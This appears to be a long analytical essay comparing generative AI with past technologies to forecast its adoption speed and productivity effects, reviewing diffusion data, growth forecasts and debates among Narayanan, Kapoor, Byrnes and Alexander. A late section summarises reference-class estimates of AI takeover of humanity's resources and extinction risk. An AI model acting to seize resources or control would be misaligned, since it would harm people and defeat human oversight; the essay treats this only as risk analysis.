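Comin and Hobijn found that the lag between a technology's invention and its arrival was 4.3 years shorter, on average, for a technology invented ten years later. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began long before computers. They noted that it couldn't continue forever. It had almost reached its limit by the end of their data, because the internet's lag averaged 8 years, and at the same rate the lag would reach zero for a technology invented in about 2002.

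Part of the recent speed comes from the study's choice of data. It includes only countries with more than ten years of records for a technology, and the records end in 2003. A country that got the internet in 1998 therefore couldn't appear, and hardly any country could have an internet lag much longer than ten years. The longest internet lags in the study are about 11 years, and the longest for computers and mobile phones, which had ten more years to spread, are about 20. This limit matters much less for the older technologies, so the decline in lags before 1950 is probably real.

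*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, extends the record to 31 technologies, with some data running to 2023. The average lag is 41 years, with averages for single technologies ranging from 2 years for 4G mobile networks to 119 for steam and motor ships. The paper also fits a curve in which the lag shrinks by a constant percentage, so it never reaches zero. Extending that curve to an invention of 2022 gives a lag of about 8 years. Using only technologies invented after 1990 gives less than 2 years, but that estimate is based on three generations of mobile network, and it counts everyone living within reach of a signal, whether or not they use it.

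Some recent technologies spread slowly. Solar power took 56 years on average, electric cars 37 and wind power 23, although the inventions date from the 1950s and 1970s. Mobile phones took 14 years in the same study. Fink and colleagues suggest that infrastructure, policy and how easily producers can expand may explain why green technologies spread at different speeds. This is consistent with the American record, in which cars reached farms before electricity did. The speed of spread seems to depend more on how much equipment people must install than on how recent the invention is.

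For generative AI, the lag in this sense is close to zero, because people in most countries could use ChatGPT within months of its release. We don't yet know how much they will use it. Fink and colleagues find that developing economies use a typical technology only 53% as intensively as rich ones, even after it has arrived. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito report in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies don't spread along a logistic curve when the measure includes intensity of use. A curve fitted to the share of people who have tried AI is therefore little help in predicting future hours of use.

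### Steam as a longer case

The steam engine spread much more slowly than light bulbs, cars, refrigerators or the internet. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical one in 1712 to pump water out of mines. It burned so much coal that it made sense mainly at coal mines, where fuel was cheap. Its back-and-forth motion suited a pump but couldn't easily turn a mill. Some early factory owners got round this by using an engine to pump water uphill, then letting the water run down over a water wheel.

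James Watt's engines used much less fuel than Thomas Newcomen's and could turn a shaft smoothly, but factories did not use steam widely until more than fifty years after Newcomen's first engine. Steamships and locomotives came about a century after that engine, once high-pressure engines had become light enough to move themselves. Farmers were still ploughing with horses two centuries after it, because steam engines were too heavy for most fields. Tractors became common only when engineers replaced steam with internal combustion.

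Steam engines did eventually drive ships, factories and ploughs, but not within the lifetime of anyone who might have predicted it in 1712. Most of the delay came from the engine's own faults, which took engineers decades to fix. By contrast, factory owners who kept their old shafts and belts could already have bought good electric motors. Steam therefore supports a slow forecast for AI only if AI's faults, such as its unreliability, also take decades to fix. So far AI models have improved much faster than steam engines did, and AI may also be able to help improve itself, which no engine could.

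The lags for steam also depend heavily on the starting date. Comin and Hobijn count steamships from the patent of 1788, and counting from Newcomen's engine instead would add 76 years to every country's lag.

### When to start the clock

The light bulb shows how much the starting date can change a forecast for AI. Half of American homes had electricity by about 1924, 45 years after Edison's lamp of 1879. But the count could also start from the first experiments with electric light in 1802 or the opening of the Pearl Street station in 1882. In his lecture slides, the economist Philippe Aghion (2025) starts the history of electricity with Werner von Siemens's dynamo of 1866.

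AI has at least four plausible starting dates. A workshop at Dartmouth College launched it as a field in 1956. In 2012 the image-recognition system AlexNet set off the modern boom in neural networks, the type of program behind today's AI. Researchers introduced the transformer, the design that most language models use, in 2017, and ChatGPT followed in 2022. The table shows when AI would reach the point electricity reached in 1924, for each pair of starting dates.

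| Electricity counted from | Years to half of US homes | AI from 1956 | AI from 2012 | AI from 2017 | AI from 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiments, 1802 | 122 | 2078 | 2134 | 2139 | 2144 |
| Siemens's dynamo, 1866 | 58 | 2014 | 2070 | 2075 | 2080 |
| Edison's lamp, 1879 | 45 | 2001 | 2057 | 2062 | 2067 |
| Pearl Street, 1882 | 42 | 1998 | 2054 | 2059 | 2064 |

The forecasts range from 1998 to 2144, even though they all use the same invention as their precedent. A sensible rule is to count from the same kind of event for both technologies. Edison's lamp was a product that customers could buy, so ChatGPT is a better match for it than the Dartmouth workshop, which was a gathering of researchers. This rule removes the strangest combinations but leaves a choice between several early AI products.

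The forecasts can now be checked against surveys by Bick, Blandin and Deming, which suggest that half of working-age Americans were using generative AI by early 2025. If the bulb's spread is dated from Edison's lamp, the forecast that starts AI's spread in 1956 was 24 years too early, and the one that starts it in 2022 was 42 years too late. Only a start date of 1980 would have given the right answer, and that year has no particular significance for AI. The comparison was never fair, because wiring a house cost a lot of money, while a household can try a chatbot for free. But since so many people already use generative AI, the bulb's slow spread is no longer a reason to expect individuals to take up AI slowly.

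History can still help forecast the delay between adoption and large effects. Clear productivity gains in factories came roughly 25 to 40 years after the first electric motor. The same delay would end between 2047 and 2062 if counted from ChatGPT, or between 2037 and 2052 if counted from AlexNet.

Large datasets have the same problem with starting dates. Comin and Hobijn date railways from the first regular service, mobile phones from the first call, and the internet from 1983, when its current protocols took effect. If they had counted from ARPANET in 1969, the internet's average lag would have been 22 years, longer than that of the personal computer or the mobile phone, and the speeding-up of technology would have looked less regular.

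### Inventions missing from the record

Adding more cases to the popular list doesn't correct its bias towards successful inventions if researchers also choose the new ones for their success. Fink and colleagues deliberately studied major technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted. That is reasonable for comparing countries, but their average of 41 years therefore applies only to technologies that eventually spread.

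To forecast a new technology, we also need the chance that it succeeds:

chance of wide use by a given year = chance it ever spreads × chance it has spread by then, if it ever does

Suppose 40% of promising technologies eventually spread, and 70% of those do so within 45 years. A new promising technology then has a 28% chance of spreading within 45 years, but someone who looks only at the successes would estimate 70%. Nobody knows the true share of successes, because nobody keeps a full list of promising technologies and people soon forget the failures.

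This correction hardly matters any more for individuals' use of generative AI, because most working-age Americans already use it. It matters more for particular uses, such as AI that runs a company's accounts without supervision, and for estimating the size of AI's effect. People remember electricity because it changed so much, so anyone who starts a forecast from electricity assumes that AI is among the most important inventions, which is part of what they should be trying to find out.

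The record also leaves out technologies that governments restrict. None of the 31 technologies in the study by Fink and colleagues is a weapon. Nuclear weapons would look like a failure in such data because only a few countries have them after more than eighty years, yet they have shaped the defence policy of countries that never built them. If the most important effects of AI come from its use in war or cyberattacks, or from the rules that governments write to prevent them, household and industrial technologies are a poor guide. Leaving out weapons also makes societies look better at adjusting to new technologies than they have been.

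### A light bulb, a dynamo or a microscope

A technology's effect depends somewhat on how quickly it is adopted. In Comin and Hobijn's model, a country that gets every technology a year later is about 2% poorer, so a ten-year delay makes it about 18% poorer. They estimate that differences in adoption lags explain at least a quarter of the income gap between countries. These figures cover all technologies together, so they can't show how much any single one contributes.

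To judge how large AI's effect could be, Baily and colleagues ask what kind of invention it is. They compare it with the light bulb, which gave a one-time gain, the dynamo, which gave longer-lasting growth, and the microscope, which made research itself more productive. If research raises output per hour by 1.5% a year, and AI makes research a fifth more productive, growth rises to 1.8%. After thirty years, output per hour would be about 9% higher than without AI, and the gap would still be widening. This assumes that new ideas don't become harder to find. If they do, that would gradually cancel the benefit.

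The most direct evidence is for gains like those from the light bulb. Baily and colleagues cite field studies in which call-centre workers became 14% more productive with an AI assistant, and programmers finished a task about 56% faster.

To count as a dynamo, AI has to be widely used, keep improving and prompt other inventions. In 2025 Baily and colleagues considered wide use the hardest of these to establish, because few firms outside large corporations had adopted AI. More have done so since. Baily and colleagues' evidence that AI prompts other inventions includes tools that help operators balance an electricity grid, and software that generates many versions of a product from requirements people set. Some of their other examples are weaker. JPMorgan Chase's contract-reading software, which the bank credited with saving 360,000 hours of work, dates from 2017 or earlier, so it is evidence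 about an older kind of AI.

The case for continuing improvement is much stronger. Baily and colleagues report that better methods halved the cost of training a model of a given size about every eight months through 2024. The graphics chips that AI runs on also became cheaper. Enough computing power for a trillion calculations a second would have cost about $1,163 in 2007 and cost $20 by 2024. That price fell 58-fold in 17 years, while light bulbs took more than a century to become 26 times as efficient.

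Much of the 2025 evidence for comparing AI to the microscope measured how often researchers used AI, which doesn't show that they discovered more. Scientists sent about seven times as many requests to Anthropic's Claude models as their share of the workforce would suggest. But tasks that Baily and colleagues class as scientific discovery made up 0.9% of all requests, and nearly half of those fell into a broad category that also covers business problems. About 60 public companies a quarter mentioned AI near a word such as "research" when talking to investors, but those mentions might mean almost anything.

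Direct tests of AI as a researcher gave mixed results. The AI Scientist's developers reported that the automated system could write a publishable paper for as little as $15. Independent evaluators found that five of its twelve proposed experiments failed because of coding errors, and that one manuscript still contained the placeholder "Conclusions Here". In early versions of their paper, Baily and colleagues cited a study reporting that AI greatly sped up the discovery of new materials. They removed the citation after the study author's university questioned whether the work was genuine.

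The mathematical proofs of 2026 are far better evidence that AI can make discoveries. In mathematics, a computer can check the answer and nobody has to run an experiment, so the proofs can't show how much faster AI will make research in medicine or engineering. But they make it harder to treat AI as just another invention like the light bulb.

Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI has the features of both a dynamo and a microscope. They expect it to have a noticeable effect on productivity, though the size of that effect is very uncertain. They point out that productivity growth could stay the same even if they are right. Earlier computer technology, including the older AI behind Amazon and Facebook, contributed to the growth of recent decades. If that contribution is now fading, generative AI has to replace it before growth can rise.

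### Growth forecasts taken from history

*AI and Growth*, by Aghion and Bunel, uses two earlier technologies to estimate how much AI could raise productivity growth over the next decade. If AI matches the effect of electricity in Europe in the 1920s, productivity will grow by an extra 1.3 percentage points a year. If it matches only the effect of computers in the United States in the late 1990s and early 2000s, the gain will be 0.8 points. Aghion and Bunel expect the effect to begin soon because they assume a delay of about thirty years, based on electricity, and start counting from the spread of machine learning in the 1990s. Counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022 would delay the effect until around 2052.

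Both precedents also cover only the best years of their technologies. If electricity had added 1.3 points a year for ten years and nothing in the rest of the 46 years between the first factory motor and 1929, it would have added an average of about 0.3 points a year. Studies also credit electrification with only a quarter to a half of the growth in American factory productivity in the 1920s. If the same was true of Europe, and the 1.3 points were Europe's whole gain, electricity would have contributed about 0.3 to 0.7 points a year.

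Their other estimate ignores history and adds up the effects on individual tasks. It uses a method developed by Daron Acemoglu, which can be simplified as

total gain = share of the economy's work that AI takes on × average cost saving on that work

If AI takes on 5% of the work and saves 15% of its cost, the gain is 0.75% over ten years, or less than 0.08 percentage points a year. If both figures are 30%, the gain is 9%, or nearly 0.9 points a year. Small disagreements about each input therefore lead to a large disagreement about growth. Acemoglu's figures give 0.07 points a year. Using other readings of the evidence, Aghion, Bunel and Jaravel get a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points, with a median of 0.68. They call the median a lower bound because it leaves out AI's effect on research, but it also leaves out obstacles such as weak competition between AI companies.

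Other forecasts fall mostly within this range. *Miracle or Myth?*, an OECD paper that also builds its forecast from tasks, estimates that AI will add 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points to the annual growth of output per hour. The forecasts listed in Cunningham (2025) range from 0.15 points, by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, to just under 1.5 points, by Goldman Sachs. The Goldman Sachs forecast covers ten years that begin only after businesses have widely adopted AI. The economist Jonathan Haskel gives a central estimate of up to 1 point for the United States and about 0.3 for Europe, according to the announcement of a talk at MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute. The table shows how much AI would add to output per hour, or to overall productivity, after ten years under each forecast.

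| Forecast | Extra growth a year, in percentage points | Gain after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | 0.7% |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 0.15 | 1.5% |
| *Miracle or Myth?* | 0.4–0.9 | 4–9% |
| Aghion and colleagues, from tasks (median) | 0.68 | 7% |
| Aghion and Bunel, from electricity and computers | 0.8–1.3 | 8–14% |
| Haskel, United States | up to 1 | up to 10% |
| Goldman Sachs | just under 1.5 | 16% |

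The highest forecast is about twenty times the lowest. Workers' reports of time saved imply that AI was already adding about half a percentage point a year to American productivity growth by spring 2026, which is close to the forecasts in the middle of the table. If those reports are roughly right, and workers use the saved time to produce more, the lowest forecasts are too low. The reports can't show whether the gain will keep growing.

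### Economists and AI researchers

AI researchers are more likely to forecast when machines will reach human ability than how fast the economy will grow. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), describes a large survey in which researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The two questions sound similar, so the 69-year gap between the answers suggests that many respondents hadn't thought the questions through, though part of it may reflect the time it takes to put a capable machine to work.

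The economists' forecasts mostly cover about ten years, so they end well before 2047, the survey's median date for machines that outperform people. A researcher could therefore accept both that date and an extra percentage point of growth until the mid-2030s. But the survey dates from 2023, and its median was 13 years earlier than the previous survey's. Sarma and colleagues note that prediction markets and models based on computing power now point to the 2030s, and that some leaders of AI companies expect human-level AI within one to four years. If they are right, it would arrive within the period the economists are forecasting, and methods that assume AI will take on only a limited share of tasks would greatly underestimate growth.

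Forecasts of the size of AI's effect also differ most at the high end. Aghion and Bunel's historical range is based on electricity and computers, and its highest figure comes from electricity. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, AI experts gave a 35% chance that AI would matter more than electricity by 2040. The historical range leaves out those outcomes.

Even a rough allowance for a much larger effect raises the average forecast. Suppose AI has a 65% chance of adding 0.7 points a year to growth and a 35% chance of adding 5 points, a figure chosen only for illustration. The average is then 2.2 points, well above every forecast in the table, although the most likely result is still 0.7. Nearly all of the difference comes from the 5-point case, which has no precedent among the inventions on the popular list.

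## Whether a general intelligence belongs in the same class

Much of the delay in the historical record was the time people took to do the work that new technologies required. An electric motor could not redesign the factory it went into, so engineers had to, and they needed about twenty years to work out that every machine should have its own motor. Owners then had to find the money, architects and electricians to rebuild. People also built roads for cars, wired houses for refrigerators and learned to use computers.

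AI might do a lot of the work itself. This is a more serious objection to the comparison than the day-one argument, because it concerns why earlier technologies spread slowly, which their first uses hardly explain. It has four steps:

1. Earlier technologies took decades to have their full effect largely because people had to find uses for them, adapt them and install them.
2. A general intelligence could do most of the mental part of that work.
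3. It could work faster than people do, and in many copies at once.
4. The main cause of the historical delay would therefore weaken, and past delays would be a poor guide to AI.

How far the conclusion holds depends on how much of the delay was work and how much was waiting:

years to put a technology to use = (skilled hours needed ÷ skilled hours available per year) + years of waiting that extra work can't shorten

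Suppose a hospital needs 20,000 hours of skilled work to reorganise around a new system, and its staff can supply 10,000 hours a year. Testing and official approval take another three years, so the change takes five years. If AI did all the skilled work in a week, the change would still take just over three years. A design studio that needed the same work but no approval would finish in a week instead of two years.

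Those figures are invented, but the historical delays also contained both parts. Redesigning lathes for individual motors was skilled work. Farmers without electricity were mostly waiting for someone to pay for the line. A general intelligence could have sped up the redesign, but it would have helped the farmers much less.

### Immigrants, settlers and substitutes

In 2024 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, put the objection in terms of reference classes. Someone who classes AI with new technologies should expect the economy to take decades to absorb it. But an economy can absorb a skilled immigrant in years, months or even weeks, if the person is already educated, enterprising and familiar with the culture. Such immigrants need some training on the job, but nobody else has to work out how to use their skills, because they look for opportunities themselves.

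Byrnes thought the AI of 2024 could not do this. He expected that it would take a new kind of learning algorithm, and that a single one would be enough for many occupations, since evolution did not design separate brains for farmers, truck drivers and architects.

In the same online discussion, Gwern distinguished AI that complements workers from AI that substitutes for them. A complement makes workers more productive, but they have to learn to use it. Artists will be learning new features of Photoshop for decades, and nobody can make a freelance artist learn them faster. With a substitute, the customer only has to decide to switch.

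Gwern used AI instead of hiring an artist to make dropcaps, the large ornamental letters that open a chapter. A good set from a human artist looked likely to cost thousands of dollars and take months of correspondence. Once the image generators Midjourney and DALL-E were good enough, Gwern stopped looking for an artist that same night. Gwern later made ten letters for a Halloween version of the website that visitors see for a few hours a year, a job too small to justify hiring anyone. This was an unusually easy case of substitution, because one person made the decision, could judge the results at a glance, and risked only an ugly letter.

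Gwern's other example is colonisation. Settlers in a gold rush could build a town almost overnight and begin displacing the people who already lived there, without waiting for anyone to change their way of life. The business equivalent would be new companies that build everything around AI and take customers from firms that are slow to reorganise. Old buildings and machinery slowed the electrification of factories. A new company has neither, but it still needs customers, capital and often a licence.

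A technology that helps workers can also come to replace them. After the world chess champion Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, he promoted a form of chess that teams a person with a computer, and argued for years that such teams could beat the strongest computers. By about 2013 the human partner no longer helped. Surveys of how slowly workers learn to use AI may be a poor guide to what happens if AI can do the work without them. Chess is a favorable case for automation, though, because the rules are complete and a bad move harms nobody.

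Byrnes thinks that resembling people would also make AI's effect larger. When a population grows, the newcomers buy things as well as make them, so demand for labour grows along with supply. Manufactured products, meanwhile, usually get cheaper as more of them are made. Both would be true of capable AI workers, since each one would add to the demand for others' work and the next one would cost less to make. Byrnes concludes that the market for them would grow explosively and never settle at a stable price.

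One reader objected that such growth would be limited by its scarcest input, perhaps chips or electricity. Byrnes replied that people or AI systems would design their way around any shortage. That is plausible over twenty years but much less so over two, because power stations and chip factories take years to build.

### The case for keeping the class

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute makes the fullest case for judging AI by earlier general-purpose technologies. They separate the development of AI from its use and argue that something limits the speed of every stage. The table combines the essay's terms with the examples and limits in Narayanan's slides about it.

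| Stage | What happens | Example | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation | Companies turn the methods into products | An AI code editor | A capable model may still be unreliable |
| Adoption | People and firms decide to use the products | Individuals making simple apps with AI | People need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
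| Diffusion | Use spreads, and organisations adapt | Factories rebuilt around electric motors | Organisations, laws and norms change slowly |

As evidence of a limit at the invention stage, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that most AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades. They also cite a study of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. This is the least convincing of their limits, because AI models have improved very quickly despite it. But their argument doesn't depend on it, since they expect AI to affect society slowly even if research speeds up enormously.

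The innovation stage has better evidence. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, needed only a few hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any person. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving allowed more realistic tests, which in turn improved the driving, but they took more than two decades. A company can't crash a million cars to learn from its mistakes, the way a program can lose a million games of chess. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same problem wherever mistakes have serious consequences and nobody can simulate the task well. Organisations also leave much of what they know unwritten, so an AI system may have to learn it separately in each workplace.

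In a review of about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, most still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. One reason for caution in adopting complex models is that they can fail in ways their developers miss. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in the company's own tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors a large number of false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been predicting sepsis from the treatment for it.

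Their reply to the generality objection is that many of these limits lie outside the AI system, so a more intelligent system wouldn't remove them. However intelligent an AI was, it couldn't do everything a medical researcher does if society didn't let it run large experiments on people. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that AI often speeds up parts of a job that weren't slowing it down. Earlier technology has already sped up the easy parts, and the rest are often slow because of regulation or other outside constraints. American air traffic control, for example, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the harm from the delay is obvious.

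### Alexander's reply and their answer

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied for the AI Futures Project that Narayanan and Kapoor had studied the most cautious users, but that the most aggressive ones determine how quickly AI spreads. A hospital may spend years choosing a sepsis tool, but its doctors can open ChatGPT on their own phones. Alexander often saw colleagues type in a treatment plan and ask whether they had missed anything. He also cited a 2024 study in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

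In his view, this happened because AI is general and somewhat like a person. A lawyer already knows how to ask a paralegal for help and can ask a chatbot in much the same way. Hardly anyone could use the older statistical software like that, so institutions had to buy it, install it and train people.

Alexander reports that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, but a reader commenting on the AI Futures Project site pointed out that the survey covered only doctors who already used language models for something. Another reader thought the important question was how long AI takes to control real processes, not how many people talk to it. That reader still had to sign some documents in pen and fax them, four decades after the people involved had started using email.

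Alexander's better argument is that a few adopters matter far more than the rest. His scenario depends mainly on AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation, employ people who are very good at using AI, and can immediately use a new model in their own research. If that research produced a much more capable system, that system could help with obstacles elsewhere, including bureaucratic ones. He grants that industrial uses that need robots and refitted factories face more barriers.

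Alexander also disputes the lesson of the self-driving car. Some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice, so learning to drive doesn't inherently take twenty years. Current AI needs far more examples than a person does, but he sees no reason to assume that it always will. One reader replied that people may learn quickly because evolution has already equipped them with much of the skill. Either way, the time a machine needs to learn depends partly on the machine, and Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong to treat it as depending mostly on roads and traffic. Their argument is stronger about what happens after the machine has learned, since even a car that drives perfectly needs permission to drive.

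Narayanan and Kapoor replied that Alexander had mostly not engaged with their argument, and that making a product available does not mean it has diffused. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users were using them on any given day. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that many doctors will hand over decisions carelessly, given malpractice law, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices.

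They also argue that self-improving AI wouldn't change the timetable, because improving a system's design doesn't remove obstacles outside it. But they concede in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does learn to improve itself. This is a large concession, because Alexander expects AI to do that.

Much of this disagreement is about which outcome to forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor have the better evidence on when AI will have changed most people's work, because that depends on the slowest adopters. But the fastest adopters determine when AI first does something very large, so how slowly a hospital buys new technology is poor evidence about that date. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this, noting in their newsletter in 2026 that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. For misuse they rely on a separate argument, that society can strengthen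 its defences.

### What slows capable people

Byrnes's comparison depends on economies absorbing talented newcomers quickly. One reader doubted that this happens within weeks or months for most immigrants. A star banker might move country and soon run an important desk at JPMorgan Chase, but the reader put such people in the top hundredth of a percent. Another reader replied that newcomers have to work to eat. Both were right, because finding a job can take weeks but reaching a position of responsibility usually takes years. Similarly, people gave chatbots odd jobs almost immediately, but hospitals still have doctors check what AI recommends.

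Licences and legal responsibility slow down even the most capable people. A surgeon who moves abroad usually has to satisfy the new country's licensing body before operating. Most professions have no equivalent way to license an AI system, so a qualified person has to sign for its work. A negligent surgeon can lose their career or be sued, but an AI system can't be penalised in these ways, so the risk stays with whoever uses it. This gives employers a good reason to be more cautious with an AI system than with an equally skilled person.

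Trust builds slowly for both human professionals and AI models, but it may spread differently. A clinic that has a bad experience with one doctor doesn't conclude that all doctors are dangerous. But thousands of copies of an AI model share the same faults, so one scandal could lead many customers to drop it at once, and a good record in one hospital could reassure hundreds of others.

Immigrants can also do physical work, such as driving a van or working in a kitchen, until they can practise a profession. AI without a robot can do only the planning and paperwork for such jobs.

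Political opposition is another limit. One reader of Byrnes's comment imagined the hostility to immigration in many countries turning into a worldwide ban on AI. Such a ban is far from likely, but countries do restrict immigration even when employers want the workers, and AI may meet more of this resistance the closer it comes to being a worker. In the forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, one contributor expects human-like AI to cause a further dispute that refrigerators never did, over whether it is conscious and whether keeping it as an unpaid worker amounts to slavery.

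In other ways the comparison understates how quickly AI could spread. AI needs no visa or housing, and a company can run a million copies of a model, whereas no country can admit a million experienced accountants in a week. But while an immigrant accountant remembers past mistakes, copies of a model don't necessarily share what they learn on the job. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that after a user helped OpenAI's o3 model work out an unfamiliar task, the experience did not change the model, so the next user had to give it the same help again.

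The immigrant comparison is a good argument against assuming that AI must take decades to spread through every job. But the jobs that admit skilled newcomers quickly are mostly those that require few licences and involve little danger, so the comparison gives little reason to expect AI to spread through every job within months.

### Which limits had fallen by 2026

In 2024 it was reasonable to describe AI as having little memory and hardly any ability to plan. By 2026, planning over long tasks was much less of an obstacle. In May, Google reported that a team of a few dozen AI agents had built an operating system for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues criticised the report in their newsletter because the "single prompt" behind the project ran to thousands of lines, Google published neither the prompt nor the code, and an AI model could have copied one of the simple operating systems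 that students often write. They still counted the project as further evidence that agents can do certain kinds of work for very long periods without getting stuck. Byrnes's test of a truly general AI is founding a company and running it for years, which is a much longer job than building that operating system.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that the most valuable new knowledge often requires experiments on people or organisations. That requirement still limits work on drugs and economic policy, but the mathematical proofs of 2026 needed no such experiments.

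Forecasting is a useful test because Narayanan and Kapoor made a definite prediction about it. They wrote in 2025 that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at predicting events such as elections, since much of the remaining error comes from chance. By mid-2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, language models had overtaken the typical member of the public but still trailed superforecasters by about 20%. The institute projected that the models would draw level around the middle of 2027. Even then, the prediction could still be right, because if people are already near the limit of accuracy, models would be expected to match them.

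The limits outside the models had changed much less. AI assisted only about one work hour in sixteen in spring 2026, and receptionists and medical secretaries used it far less than its abilities would suggest. Narayanan's favourite example is radiology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because within five years AI would read scans better than they could. Employment in radiology is projected to grow for decades. Narayanan says in his slides about the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that this doesn't seem to be because radiologists are better than AI at any particular skill.

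Radiology is good evidence that skill at a job's central task isn't enough to replace the worker. It is weaker evidence about a general intelligence, because scan-reading software can't also talk to surgeons, decide which patients need a scan, or deal with a broken machine. Someone who accepts the generality objection would therefore expect such software not to replace radiologists. The AI of 2026 is somewhere between a narrow tool and a general intelligence. It can replace people in some software and illustration work, where mistakes do little harm or are easy to find, but it remains a complement to workers in most jobs.

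### Choosing the class

If AI is partly a tool and partly a worker, no single reference class is obviously right. In 2023 Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, argued that "technology" is too broad to be a reference class. Ploughs, butterfly hair clips, glucose monitors and computer viruses are all technology, but their effects have little in common. People who use the class to show that technology turns out well tend to leave out nuclear and chemical weapons. Elmore thinks one could just as accurately call AI a weapon or, once it is generally intelligent, an "alien mind". She would rather reason about AI's specific features and use narrow classes for narrow questions, such as using other machine-learning models to predict what AI will be able to do.

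A reader defended the broad class by arguing that more cases give a more reliable estimate. In the reader's view, nobody can know that a general intelligence belongs with, say, self-replicating bioweapons, because nobody has one to examine. The reader concluded that the only honest class is all technology, and compared the choice to a bone marrow transplant that kills up to two thirds of patients but is worth having because everyone who refuses it dies.

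Extra cases reduce random error, but they don't help if they are the wrong kind. Adding a thousand hair clips would make the estimate more precise but no more relevant to AI. The transplant analogy also assumes that going without AI would be fatal, which is the point in dispute. Another reader argued more modestly that "new technology is usually good" is a sensible starting point as long as enough evidence can override it. This is compatible with great concern about AI because, as a third reader remarked, someone can expect AI to turn out well and still consider a 10% chance of catastrophe far too high.

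Trying several reference classes shows how much the choice matters. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collected figures for how often past events of various kinds led to extinction or to a newcomer taking over resources. The table shows some of his estimates for a fifty-year period. The averages give more weight to the figures he considers more informative.

| Reference class | What the figure measures | Average | Highest |
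|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | Share of other species that die out | 6.7% | 67% |
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | Share of resources the new species controls | 6.0% | 50% |
| Past inventions that seemed threatening | Chance of human extinction | 3.9% | 6.3% |
| Past major inventions | Chance of transforming society | 13.7% | 17.8% |
| Governments and companies | Share of resources they control | 20% | 50% |
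| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.3% | 58.5% |
| Known threats such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0.005% | 0.056% |

The species figures draw on cases such as the large animals that died out soon after people reached a new region, and the island birds that invasive mammals wiped out. The average is much lower than the worst case partly because Freitas-Groff allows for humans being exceptional, as most new species do far less damage than humans.

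There is little evidence behind the figure for threatening inventions, because none has caused human extinction. Freitas-Groff's method starts from a neutral assumption and, after n harmless inventions, estimates the chance that the next one will be fatal as 0.5/(n + 1). Seven cases give about 6% and eighty give about 0.6%, roughly the range he reports. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how finely one divides up the inventions. He also warns that it is sensitive to the starting assumption.

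Freitas-Groff combines the classes in different ways and gets a chance of human extinction from AI by 2070 of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. He estimates that AI will control 5% to 60% of humanity's resources. Critics call this sort of exercise "reference-class tennis", in which each side argues from its favourite class and nobody learns anything. He replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which ones a high or low estimate depends on. He is right, and that is useful, but the top of his extinction range is more than 1,600 times the bottom, which doesn't narrow the disagreement much, and he describes the work as rough.

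Narayanan and Kapoor think that no useful reference class exists for catastrophic risk from AI, though they rely on one for how fast AI will spread. This may be consistent, since economists have data on the spread of many technologies but none on human extinctions. But the lack of a reference class is no reason to assume the risk is small. Alexander, writing for the AI Futures Project, draws a comparison with early March 2020, when the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps on the new coronavirus. One, which proved right, extrapolated its growth, while the other trusted that very bad outcomes are rare. Alexander admits that he could equally have chosen a scare that came to nothing, such as Halley's Comet in 1910, so the example shows only that relying on a low base rate can fail badly when current evidence points the other way.

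### Whether our era is likely to be special

deBoer, who proposed the indoor plumbing test, has a more general argument for expecting nothing extraordinary. He supposes that the human species will last about 300,000 years in all. A long life covers 100 of them, or 0.03%, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the most important period in history fell within it. He adds that people naturally overestimate the importance of their own times.

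Alexander answers in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* that the calculation depends on whether one expects events to be spread evenly over years, people or something else. Calendar years suit asteroid strikes, which are equally likely in any century, but not playwrights, who are more common when more people are alive. About 7% of all the humans who have ever lived are alive now. For inventions, he thinks the best measure is technological and economic progress, which has been extremely uneven.

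World output has grown from about $40 trillion to $120 trillion a year during deBoer's lifetime, so two thirds of all growth in output, measured in dollars, has happened since he was born. Alexander prefers to measure growth in logarithms, which count equal percentage gains equally, so a rise from 10 bushels of corn to 100 matters far more than one from 10,000 to 10,100. By that measure, about 20% of economic growth has happened in deBoer's lifetime, and a similar calculation for productivity gives about 15%. Alexander settles on 15% as the chance that the most important advance so far came in deBoer's lifetime. Two changes have been as large as agriculture or industry, so he doubles this to get about a 30% chance of another in our lifetimes.

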